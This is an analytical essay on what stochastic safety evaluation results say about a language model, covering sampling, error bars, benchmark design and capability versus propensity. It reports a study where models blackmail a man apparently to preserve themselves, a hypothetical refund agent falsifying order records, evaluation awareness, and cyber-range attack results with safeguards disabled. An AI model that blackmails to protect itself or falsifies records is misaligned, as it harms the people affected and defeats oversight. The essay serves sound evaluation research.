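# Whether safety evaluation results describe a stochastic model or only its sampled instances

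## Models, runs and instances in a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests a language model for harmful behaviour. A tester gives the model a task or a conversation, then records and scores its output. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results as evidence about it. But a language model gives different outputs to the same input, so the tester sees only a few of the vast number of possible outputs and has to decide what those few are evidence of.

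Suppose a tester connects a model to a company's customer-support system, gives it one refund dispute, and repeats the task 20 times from the same starting point. In 19 runs the model handles the dispute acceptably, but in one it falsifies the order record so that the customer's claim fails. This could be a fact about the model, which would then have a tendency to falsify records about 5% of the time. It could be a fact about the setup, meaning the particular prompt, tools and settings, in which case another tester with a different prompt might have seen no harmful runs, or ten. Or it could be a fact about only that one run. The developer would need to retrain the model on the first reading, but might only need to change the prompt on the second.

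*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) distinguishes descriptive statements, which summarise observed outcomes, from inferential claims, which generalise beyond them. "The scorer judged one run in 20 harmful" is a descriptive statement. Any claim that goes beyond the observed runs is inferential, and whether it is valid depends on the process that produced those runs.

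### How a model produces a run

A model, in the sense used here, is a fixed set of trained weights: the numbers that training adjusted and that stay put afterwards. It works in text tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the weights yield a score for every text token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula known as the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

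p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) ÷ [the sum of exp(z(j)/T) over every text token j]

Here z(i) is the score of text token i, and T is the temperature, a number set by whoever runs the model. A sampling procedure draws one text token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation repeats on the longer text.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent with only four possible next steps, each standing in for a single text token.

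| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The weights and scores are the same in all three temperature columns. If denying the request leads to the harmful run, the chance of seeing at least one such run in 20 is under 2% at temperature 0.5, about 32% at temperature 1 and about 81% at temperature 2.

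Lowering the temperature to get less variable results is risky because it can change what the test measures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1. The expected score is 2/3 at temperature 1 but 3/4 at temperature 0, where the model always gives the answer it finds more likely. The softmax never gives any text token a probability of exactly zero, but another common sampling setting, top-k, keeps only the k most likely tokens and sets the rest to zero, so a continuation can be rare under one setting and impossible under another.

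The randomness comes from outside the weights. In *Heads or Tails*, Simmons (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function, which takes a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a text token. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, two copies of a model will produce the same run if they have the same input, sampling code and stream of pseudo-random numbers, and if the arithmetic gives the same results.

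At temperature 0 the procedure always takes the most likely token, with no random draw, but in practice outputs often still vary. Servers process requests in batches of changing size, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) classifies the cause as numerical rather than stochastic. In an experiment for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, 1,000 temperature-0 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" came out in 80 different versions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the experimenters switched to routines whose results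 don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### The tree of possible runs

Every text token the procedure draws becomes part of the input for the next one. The part of a run that already exists is its prefix. *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) gives the probability of a whole run as the product of the probabilities of its text tokens, each given the prefix before it. The possible runs therefore form a tree with the prompt as its root. Each possible next text token opens a branch, and a complete run is one path from root to leaf. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) uses the same picture for steps of reasoning. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of just 20 text tokens, whereas the tester in the refund case has seen 20 paths in total.

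In an ordinary chat, two branches may differ only in wording. Such differences matter more when software executes the text as an instruction. For example, one run might query a database for active accounts and another for active and pending accounts. The queries are nearly identical, but they return different records, so each run continues from different information.

Nobody can list every branch of such a tree. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, write that an ideal evaluation would describe the whole distribution of behaviour for every possible input, but that in practice many evaluations report an average or an extreme case. A tester can still explore the tree locally. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, choose a sentence in a model's written reasoning and regenerate everything after it 100 times. They tried this on a scenario in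 which models blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences in which the model declared that its survival came first had almost no effect on whether it went on to blackmail him. Someone who read such a declaration just before the threat in a single transcript would probably have concluded that it had a large effect.

The branching is also uneven. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cut models' reasoning off at various points, sampled eight final responses from each prefix, and scored how often their outcomes differed on a scale from 0 to 1. By the 20% mark, the score was already below 0.2 (a 95-to-5 split would score 0.19). Twenty continuations from that point therefore give much less information than 20 runs from the start, because the prefix has mostly settled the result. The tester in the refund case started each run from the root, which is the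 better design for measuring how often the harm happens.

### Weights, setup, run and instance

People use "the model" to mean several different things, and much of the disagreement about evaluation results depends on this ambiguity. The weights stay the same across all 20 runs. The setup is everything else that affects a run or its score: prompts, sampling settings, tools, safeguards and the scoring rule. In Chouldechova and colleagues' notation, a response depends on the prompt and on configuration parameters such as the temperature, and a separate judge decides whether the response counts as harmful. A stricter judge could classify three of the 20 runs as harmful instead of one, using the same transcripts.

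A run is one path through the tree. An instance is the model working in one conversation or task after release, and it differs from a test run in ways that are hard to remove. It has a real customer, perhaps a memory of earlier conversations, and a live database that changes from hour to hour. Fixing the random numbers doesn't remove these differences. A deployed instance also usually starts from an input that no tester used. It follows only one path, so if the agent falsifies a customer's order record, the 19 good runs don't help that customer.

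### Types and tokens

Philosophers call a general thing a type and each of its occurrences a token. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced these terms in 1906 with the example of counting the words in a book. A page usually has about twenty "the"s, which count as twenty words if each token is counted, but they are all tokens of the one English word "the". Liebesman's *Types and Tokens*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses counting to show which sense of "word" a speaker means. A note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" has four words if you count tokens and two if you count types.

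The tester tested 20 things if we count runs, and one if we count models. Some statements apply only to the type, here the model, and not to its tokens, the runs. "The" is the most common word in English, but no single printed "the" is common, and likewise no single run is harmful 5% of the time. Other facts apply only to a token, as a smudge on one printed "the" is not a flaw in the English word. The question about the 20 runs is then whether the harm belongs to the model, as frequency belongs to the word, or only to the run in which it occurred, like the smudge. This leads into a philosophical dispute over when something true of tokens is also true of their type.

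Engineers use "token" for the units of text a model produces. In Peirce's terms, their vocabulary of 50,000 "tokens" is a list of types, and each appearance of a type in an output is a new token of it. Below, "text token" always means the engineers' unit, and "token" alone has Peirce's sense. Peirce also wrote of "instances" of a type, but "instance" here keeps its meaning of a model at work in deployment.

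### Three kinds of safety claim

"The model can do X", "the model does X at a certain rate" and "the model never does X" are different claims, and the 20 runs provide different evidence about each.

One harmful run is strong evidence that a model can produce the harm. Kaur (2026) quantifies this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a testing procedure has a probability ε of reporting a harm that the model cannot produce, then a finding that the tester reproduces multiplies by 1/ε the odds that the model can produce it. With a false-alarm probability of 1 in 50, the odds rise fiftyfold. A clean sample barely changes the odds when the harm is rare, because a model capable of a rare harm would usually produce a clean sample too.

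"Can" needs a definition, because under plain sampling every possible text has some probability above zero, so in principle any model can write anything. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) rules out lucky guesses by counting a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success reaches a stated threshold. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives a similar warning about failures. A single failed item is not enough for a diagnosis, because ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer could have caused it. Both works are about skills, where people want reliability, and a threshold that suits a skill looks too high for a harm. A bank would consider an agent capable of sending money to a thief even if it did so only one time in 20. How much a single result shows also depends on the task, since luck could easily explain one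 correct answer to a yes/no question but is much less likely to explain working attack code on a single try.

The runs give an imprecise estimate of the rate, 5%. Miller's formula for the standard error of a yes-or-no score gives 4.9 percentage points, about as large as the estimate itself. If the runs are independent, the chance of exactly one harmful run in 20 is about 17% at a true rate of 1%, 38% at 5%, and 14% at 15%. Twenty runs are barely enough to distinguish a 1% problem from a 15% problem, though a developer would presumably treat the two quite differently.

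The harmful run refutes the claim of "never", at least for that setup. Twenty clean runs would not have established it either, because a behaviour with a true rate of 5% fails to appear in 20 runs about 36% of the time. How strong the evidence from a longer series of clean runs would be depends on how rare the behaviour is. Plain sampling gives nothing a probability of zero, so a serious claim of "never" must either rest on some part of the setup that blocks the behaviour or mean that the rate is too low to matter. For example, an agent without permission to edit the order database will not falsify the records in it, whatever its weights.

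Now suppose the tester rewrites the prompt, runs the task another 20 times and sees no harm. It is still true that the model can falsify records. The claim that it never does so is still false for the old prompt, and is unsettled for the new one. The rate may have dropped, or the new runs may have missed the harm by chance. If the rate did drop, it is unclear whether the model has one rate that the first test overstated or a separate rate for each prompt.

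There are four views of what an evaluation result describes. On the probability view, the model fixes a probability of harm and the runs estimate it, much as Miller treats a score as a mean plus a random part. On the disposition view, the runs are evidence of what the model can do and tends to do, and these traits are examples of what Burden and colleagues call latent constructs. On the setup view, which Kaur states explicitly, a harm rate is a property of the model, the testing procedure and the scoring rule taken together, not of the model alone. On the persona view, the good or bad behavior belongs to a conversation, or to a recurring character that the model produces as a simulator produces a simulacrum in Simmons' vocabulary.

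## The view that results estimate a probability fixed by the model

On the probability view, the weights and setup fix the probability of a harmful run before the first run. If the tester in the refund case could run the agent on the same dispute a million times, the share of harmful runs would settle close to that probability. The 5% from 20 runs is a rough estimate of it. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, similarly describes an evaluation result as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity".

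### Why the probability is a definite number

The weights and sampling settings give every possible run a probability, and the scoring rule counts each run as harmful or harmless. The probability of harm from a given starting point is therefore the total probability of the harmful runs:

p = the sum, over every possible run r, of P(r) × h(r)

Here P(r) is the probability of run r, and h(r) is 1 if r is harmful under the scoring rule and 0 if not. There are far too many possible runs to compute this sum, but every term in it has a definite value. If the agent uses outside software, the setup must also specify how that software responds, or with what probabilities.

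A model's runs come from a better-defined source than most samples in science, because a random number generator picks each text token. A pollster has to argue that the people who answered the phone resemble a random sample of voters, but the tester of a model doesn't need such an argument. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a tester can also put the same question to a model again from scratch, whereas a person who sits an exam twice remembers the first attempt, and a doctor can't undo a treatment to repeat it. The runs can therefore be independent, and the average of independent runs gets closer to p as their number grows.

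Some tests don't require sampling. Miller gives the example of a multiple-choice test on which the model answers with its first text token. The tester can read the probability of the correct letter directly from the softmax, which sampled answers would only approximate. This doesn't work when the model reasons in writing before it answers, which rules out most tests of agents. But the example makes it hard to claim that the probability is merely a statistical fiction, since anyone with access to the weights can compute it.

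### Two sources of error

Most evaluations use many tasks rather than one, and then the score also depends on which tasks the testers chose. Miller's framework deals with this by supposing that the questions came at random from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. The score on question i is

s(i) = x(i) + ε(i)

where x(i) is the average score the model would get on that question over endless runs, and ε(i) is the luck of the particular run, which averages out to zero. The quantity of interest is μ, the mean of x over the whole super-population. If the tester uses n questions and runs each one K times, the variance of the mean score, as an estimate of μ, is

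Var(mean score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) ÷ n

Var(x) measures how much the model's expected score varies between questions. σ² is the variance of a single run's score on one question, which equals x(1 − x) for a yes-or-no score, and E[σ²] is its average over questions. Only E[σ²] is divided by K, because repeating a question averages out the variation between runs but not the variation between questions. Adding questions reduces both terms. The square root of the expression is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score.

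Miller works through the case where the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12, and E[σ²], the average of x(1 − x), is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one run per question (K = 1), the variance is (1/12 + 1/6)/n = 1/(4n). The table below gives the results for other values of K, along with the standard errors for a test of 100 questions. The last column leaves out Var(x), for reasons explained below.

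| Runs per question | Variance, as a multiple of 1/n | Standard error for all such questions (points) | Standard error for these 100 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1/9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 2.9 | 0 |

Running every question a second time removes a third of the variance, and no number of further runs can remove more than two thirds in total. Using the second hundred runs on 100 new questions would have removed half. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that, for a fixed total number of runs, the mean score is most precise when the tester covers as many different questions as possible. In the paper's example, 400 runs spread over 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread over 10. The example assumes that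 differences between questions produce five times as much variance as luck does. That ratio is higher than any found in the paper's experiments, but with a ratio of one the standard error would still be about 65% lower.

However, running each question once doesn't show whether failures are spread evenly across questions or concentrated in a few, which a safety team would want to know. Suppose an agent falsifies records in 5% of a company's refund disputes overall. It might have a 5% chance of doing so in every dispute, or it might do so half the time in a tenth of the disputes and never in the rest, perhaps because something in those disputes triggers it. If the tester draws disputes at random and runs each one once, the results look the same either way, since each run has a 5% chance of being harmful. Repeat runs would reveal the difference, because in the second case the harmful runs would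 be concentrated in the same disputes.

The 20 runs in the refund case have the opposite weakness, because they all use one dispute. If harm is confined to a tenth of disputes, the tester has a 90% chance of picking a dispute where it never happens and seeing 20 clean runs. Miller's formula can't give an error bar for disputes in general, because Var(x) can't be estimated from one dispute. The 5% result's standard error of 4.9 points applies only to that dispute.

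### These questions or all such questions

A claim about the questions in a test needs different error bars from a claim about all similar questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the US standards agency's guidance on evaluation statistics, calls performance on the questions in the test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so Var(x) drops out and the only remaining error comes from random variation between runs. This gives the last column of the table.

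Wang gives an example without this luck. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each model always gives the same answer when asked the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But with another 100 questions, either score could easily have differed by five, so the result is almost no evidence that the second model is better at such questions generally.

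The difference can be very large. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with web search on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use, and repeated every question 64 times. It scored 22.7% on the 53 easiest questions, with a 95% interval of about 9 points either side for all questions of that kind. Their variance figures imply an interval of only about 1 point either side for the 53 questions themselves. The 64 repetitions removed almost all the uncertainty due to random variation between runs, but did not reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. Anyone who mistook the narrow interval for the wide one would think they knew GPT-4o's success rate on such questions to within a point, when it could plausibly be 15% or 30%.

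Treating all 3,392 answers (53 × 64) as independent would give an interval of about 1.4 points either side, which fits neither claim. Miller warns against pooling answers this way because answers to the same question are not independent draws from the super-population. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula in their methods section but report the wide intervals.

The right claim depends on what the tester wants to know. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where only the fixed list matters. A safety team might be in a similar position if it had to confirm that a new version of a model refuses 50 specific requests that an earlier version granted. Usually, though, the team cares about requests that nobody has written down yet, so it needs the wider interval.

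The difference between two models can be easier to measure than either model's own rate, because both models can take the same test. If the same questions are hard for both, comparing their results question by question cancels much of the error from the choice of questions. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models that score around 50% need to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant on a standard statistical test. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. A developer may therefore be able to show that a new release is less harmful than the last one without knowing either model's rate precisely.

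### How much the scores of real agents vary

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies when the same setup is run repeatedly. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults for agents to repair, with automated tests that check each repair. They made six agents by combining three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands). They ran each agent on the full set ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 repair attempts.

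Each agent's lowest and highest scores in ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce them. In one pair of temperature-0 runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 text tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The agent put its repair in the wrong place and failed in the first run, but succeeded in the second. A developer who runs a benchmark once before a change and once after it could easily mistake random variation of this size for an improvement of two or three points. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting 1 point takes about 36.

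The scatter is what we would expect if the probability view is right. If each task has a fixed probability of success and the runs are independent, the scores should form roughly a bell curve, and their standard deviation on 500 tasks can't be more than about 2.2 points. All the standard deviations were below that limit, and the scores passed a test for a bell curve in 11 of the 12 combinations of agent and temperature. This support is fairly weak, because ten scores are not many for such a test. But the scores could have failed these checks, for instance if a server fault had spoiled hundreds of tasks in the same run.

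The results also show that the probability of success varied widely between tasks. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try. If every task had had a 34.4% chance of being solved, the agent would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five tries and fewer than 1% of them all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so the agent must have nearly always failed many tasks and nearly always solved a fair number of others.

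In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed, on its page "SWE-bench Verified", after an OpenAI audit found tests that reject correct repairs. This undermines the scores as measures of programming ability, but the finding about variance still stands, because the same agent got different scores on different tries when marked by the same tests. With better tests the spread might have been somewhat larger or smaller.

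If each task has a stable probability of success, a few runs should help predict later ones. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) examines this for the chance that an agent succeeds at a task 60 times out of 60. Projecting directly from each task's success rate in ten runs gave an average error of 12 points. This is because a task the agent solved ten times out of ten looks certain, but with a true success rate of 97%, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be only 16%. The error fell to 5 points with a method that first estimates how success rates are distributed across all the tasks, instead of assuming an even spread as Miller's worked example does.

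Mustahsan and colleagues propose that testers report how the variance divides between questions and luck, in addition to the score. They use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, a measure from psychology and medicine. In Miller's notation it is

ICC = Var(x) ÷ (Var(x) + E[σ²])

An ICC of 1 means that each question gets the same result every time, and an ICC of 0 means that all questions have the same probability of success and their results differ only by chance. In Miller's even-spread example, the ICC is 1/3. GPT-4o's ICC on GAIA was 0.56 on the easiest questions and 0.30 on the hardest, so about 70% of the variance on the hardest questions was due to chance.

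The ICC is useful for safety because the same average can arise in different ways. NIST gives the example of two tasks, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether logical arguments were valid, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their results varied more from one table question to another. If a harmful behaviour had a high ICC, a developer could hope to find the particular situations that cause it, whereas with a low ICC there might be no such situations.

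The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is less convincing as a measure of how consistent an agent is. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.63, twice GPT-4o's, and Mustahsan and colleagues take this as a sign of greater consistency. But their figures imply that the variance between runs of the same question also doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.09. The ICC rose only because the differences between questions grew even more. GPT-4o's results varied little because it failed these questions more than 93% of the time. Running each question only a few times also inflates the ICC, because chance then makes the questions look more different than they are. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest questions was 0.43 after two runs per question and 0.30 after 64.

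### Nobody drew the questions at random

The super-population is the weakest part of the view. A standard error for "all such questions" estimates how much the score would change if someone drew another random set of questions, but nobody drew the first set at random. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of how researchers build benchmarks, reports that 12.3% of the benchmarks it reviewed took their questions entirely from datasets that happened to be available, and another 27.0% did so in part. In 55.2%, the builders defined a range of tasks and deliberately picked items from it for at least part of the benchmark.

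Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state that they did not randomly sample the tasks in *SaaS-Bench*, a benchmark of 106 office tasks in business software. A language model drafted the tasks, and experts criticised, revised or rejected them. In safety work the selection is often more extreme. Someone who spends a week looking for prompts that make a model misbehave will collect prompts that are, by design, nothing like those of ordinary customers.

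Hand-picking questions causes two problems. Statistics can do much more about the first, which is that the questions may not be independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. Miller shows how to correct for such groups. For DROP, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. A safety benchmark that consists of many rewordings of a few scenarios needs the same correction.

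The harder problem is that a benchmark may contain the wrong proportions of easy and difficult questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats this mathematically, as a mismatch between the difficulties in a benchmark and those its users care about. Suppose the refund agent falsifies records in 10% of difficult disputes and 1% of easy ones. A benchmark that is half difficult disputes would give a rate of 5.5%. If only a tenth of customers' disputes are difficult, the rate among customers would be 1.9%. Adding more disputes to the benchmark in the same proportions would only make the 5.5% estimate more precise. A tester who knows both mixtures can reweight the results, but no one could tell from the benchmark's scores alone that this was necessary.

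A defender of the probability view can reply that part of it doesn't depend on the super-population. The claim that the agent has a certain probability of harm on each tested task requires only that the runs be random, and they are. For the wider claim, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) offers the best reply, which is to treat tasks as draws from the process that built and graded the benchmark. The builders of SaaS-Bench could repeat their procedure and would get a different set of tasks. The population is then everything the procedure might have produced, and the standard error has a sensible interpretation as an estimate of how much the score might have differed if the same people had built the benchmark again.

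This can also be tested, at least roughly. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new safety questions in the same area as an existing benchmark and checks whether models keep their ranking, treating the old and new questions as coming from two sampling processes. If the rankings differ, the old scores did not generalise as far as people assumed, but the difference alone doesn't show whether the cause is the models or how the questions were constructed.

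The reply seems sound, but it narrows the claim. Hardy and colleagues themselves note that generalising to more tasks of the same kind doesn't show that a benchmark represents real uses. To estimate the rate among customers, the tester has to sample from customers' cases. The company in the refund example presumably keeps records of past disputes and could draw 200 of them at random. For an agent in a situation that no customer has yet created, there are no records, so the tester has to judge which situations are likely.

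More tasks also can't average out something the tester never varied. Hardy and colleagues measured how reliably nine benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the benchmarks used only two scaffolds, and the rest used three. They calculate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability by less than 0.1, because it would still be uncertain how each model would do with a different scaffold. Similarly, a tester who runs 1,000 randomly drawn disputes through one prompt and one set of tools would have a good estimate of the harm rate only for that prompt and those tools.

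## The view that results show what the model can do and tends to do

A company with a refund agent will eventually change the agent's prompt or tools, so it needs to know more than the harm rate under the ones it tested. On the disposition view, test runs can help because they are evidence of the model's lasting traits. Its capabilities are what it can do under suitable conditions, and its propensities are what it tends to do. The model has both even when nobody is running it, just as a glass is fragile even when nothing is hitting it.

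### The fragile glass

Fragility is the usual example of a disposition, a property that consists in how something would behave if a certain trigger occurred. Philosophers have found two standard difficulties with the obvious conditional definition, that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

First, something can mask a disposition. A glass in thick bubble wrap is still fragile, even though it won't break when struck. Second, a disposition can vanish when its trigger appears. Suppose a device detects an approaching hammer and instantly toughens the glass. The glass is fragile until someone swings the hammer, yet no hammer would ever break it. Philosophers call this kind of interference a fink. A fink can also work in reverse, by making a tough glass brittle just before the blow.

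Masks are common in AI systems. A missing permission to edit the order database is one, since it hides what the refund agent would do with access. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, could be another. Finks are harder to find, because the weights stay fixed during a run, so nothing can remove a disposition between the request and the answer. But a whole service could have one, for instance if it passed every dangerous-looking conversation to a second, more cautious model before the first one answered. Testers can also create a reverse fink by accident, if they retrain a model to find out whether it can do something and the retraining gives it an ability it didn't have.

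The comparison with glass is limited because nearly every wine glass breaks if it falls on stone, whereas an agent that falsifies records 5% of the time is like a glass that breaks in one fall out of 20. A single safe landing is very weak evidence that such a glass is tough, even if no mask or fink interfered.

### What "can" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional definition to language models. Roughly, a model has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and don't assume that models have intentions.

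They reach this definition by ruling out simpler ones. One success isn't enough to show a capability, because a program that ignored its input and picked every token at random could, with enormous luck, write a correct proof, and nobody would say it was able to prove theorems. Success therefore has to be reliable, meaning that it occurs across a range of suitable tasks. A single failure doesn't rule out a capability either. Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may still get it wrong in bad light, and a model may fail under one prompt and succeed under another.

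This suggests that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions (prompt, sampling settings, tools). Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning practitioners work with this definition, but Harding and Sharadin reject it because a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, it will get "What is 23 + 34?" right without doing the addition. A prompt that supplied every answer would give the model a perfect score on an arithmetic test.

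The "trying" condition excludes such cases. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at that task. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test, in which the output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. If the model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model told to answer 57 fails the first half of the test. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second half, even if its first answer happened to be 57.

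The full definition is that a model can do a task if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries, across many examples of the task. A tester runs many examples under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that weren't attempts, such as refusals, instead of counting them as failures, and checks how often the rest succeeded. The evidence gets weaker as the tester discards more outputs, since a model that attempted only two tasks out of 100 and got both right gives little evidence that it succeeds reliably.

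Harding and Sharadin let the threshold for "reliably" vary with the capability and don't give it a number. For a harm such as hate speech, they accept that a single situation that brings it out may be enough to cause concern.

In the refund case, the agent changed an order record in one of 20 runs, and the customer's claim failed. The agent may have falsified the record or botched an update. To find out which, the tester could also give it disputes in which the true record defeats the claim. If the agent alters records only when the truth would favour the customer, falsification is the better explanation. If it alters them equally often in both kinds of dispute, the cause is more likely a fault in how it handles records.

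Harding and Sharadin's test needs adapting here, however, because it compares one output with another, and a sampled model's output often differs between runs even when the input is identical. The tester has to compare rates instead. If the model changed records in 5% of runs, the tester would need about 60 runs on the altered disputes before finding no changed records would be surprising. It might take less compute to restart the harmful run just before the edit, with a different record in the prefix, and sample many continuations from there.

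The analysis deals fairly well with masks, such as a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. Harding and Sharadin say that a model behind this filter still has the general ability to produce harmful outputs but lacks that ability in that deployment. The company running the filter cares mostly about the deployment, while anyone worried about stolen weights should care about the model without the filter.

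The disposition view has more trouble with a model that never tries. Harding and Sharadin argue that the usual training against harmful outputs mostly changes how often a model attempts them, and leaves its success rate when it does attempt them about the same. Their evidence is that certain prompts get around the training and that a little further training undoes it. But if the training worked perfectly, no prompt could ever get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would then say the model had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin suggest adding a condition, borrowed from work on human abilities, that the model must also have some action practically available to it that would lead to success. For a text model, they measure how available an action is by the probability that the model produces text that carries it out. So in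 its hardest case, the disposition view relies on output probabilities, as the probability view does from the start.

### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated company networks on which models attempt multi-step cyberattacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this model, from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to complete all the steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved later in training.

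| Checkpoint | Attempts finished | 95% Wilson interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Reported in May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

A Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within about two standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible rate. It works better than the usual formula when there are few attempts.

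Both results show that the model can complete the attack, since 32 steps are too many to get through by luck and the lower limits on the success rates are far from zero. Even if the April checkpoint's true rate was only 11%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have had about a 69% chance of at least one success. AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has network access. The range had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say how the model would do against a well-defended network. AISI also explicitly directed the model to attack, so the result is no evidence that the model tends to attack networks when nobody asks it to.

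The results don't establish that the newer checkpoint has a higher success rate on this range. The intervals overlap a lot, and although overlap alone doesn't settle the matter, a direct comparison supports the same conclusion. If the nine successes were assigned at random among the 20 attempts, the two groups would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. Other evidence suggests the newer checkpoint is better. It finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also describes the later version as much stronger.

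These two results may not be about one model. AISI calls such checkpoints "later iterations of the same model", and both have the same commercial name. But if a model is a fixed set of weights, they are two models, and Harding and Sharadin also distinguish models this way. Pooling the attempts would give 9 out of 20, a rate of 45% that might be true of neither. According to Epoch AI, the shared name misled some people into arguing that Mythos Preview was no better at cyber tasks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was true of the early version but not the later one.

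A capability in one checkpoint can still be indirect evidence that another has it. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a model needs very little extra training to succeed, it probably had the ability already. Whether this applies to Cooling Tower depends on how much training separated the two checkpoints, which AISI doesn't mention in its posts.

AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the hardest one in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled and warns that the results don't describe the models in public use. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs. The Wilson interval for that success rate is 76–100%,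 so even a demanding reading of "reliably" seems justified.

### Propensities and the ideal band

"Can" leaves open how often a model does something when it has a choice. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a way to measure this. They start from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. In its standard form, the chance that someone answers a question correctly is

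P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

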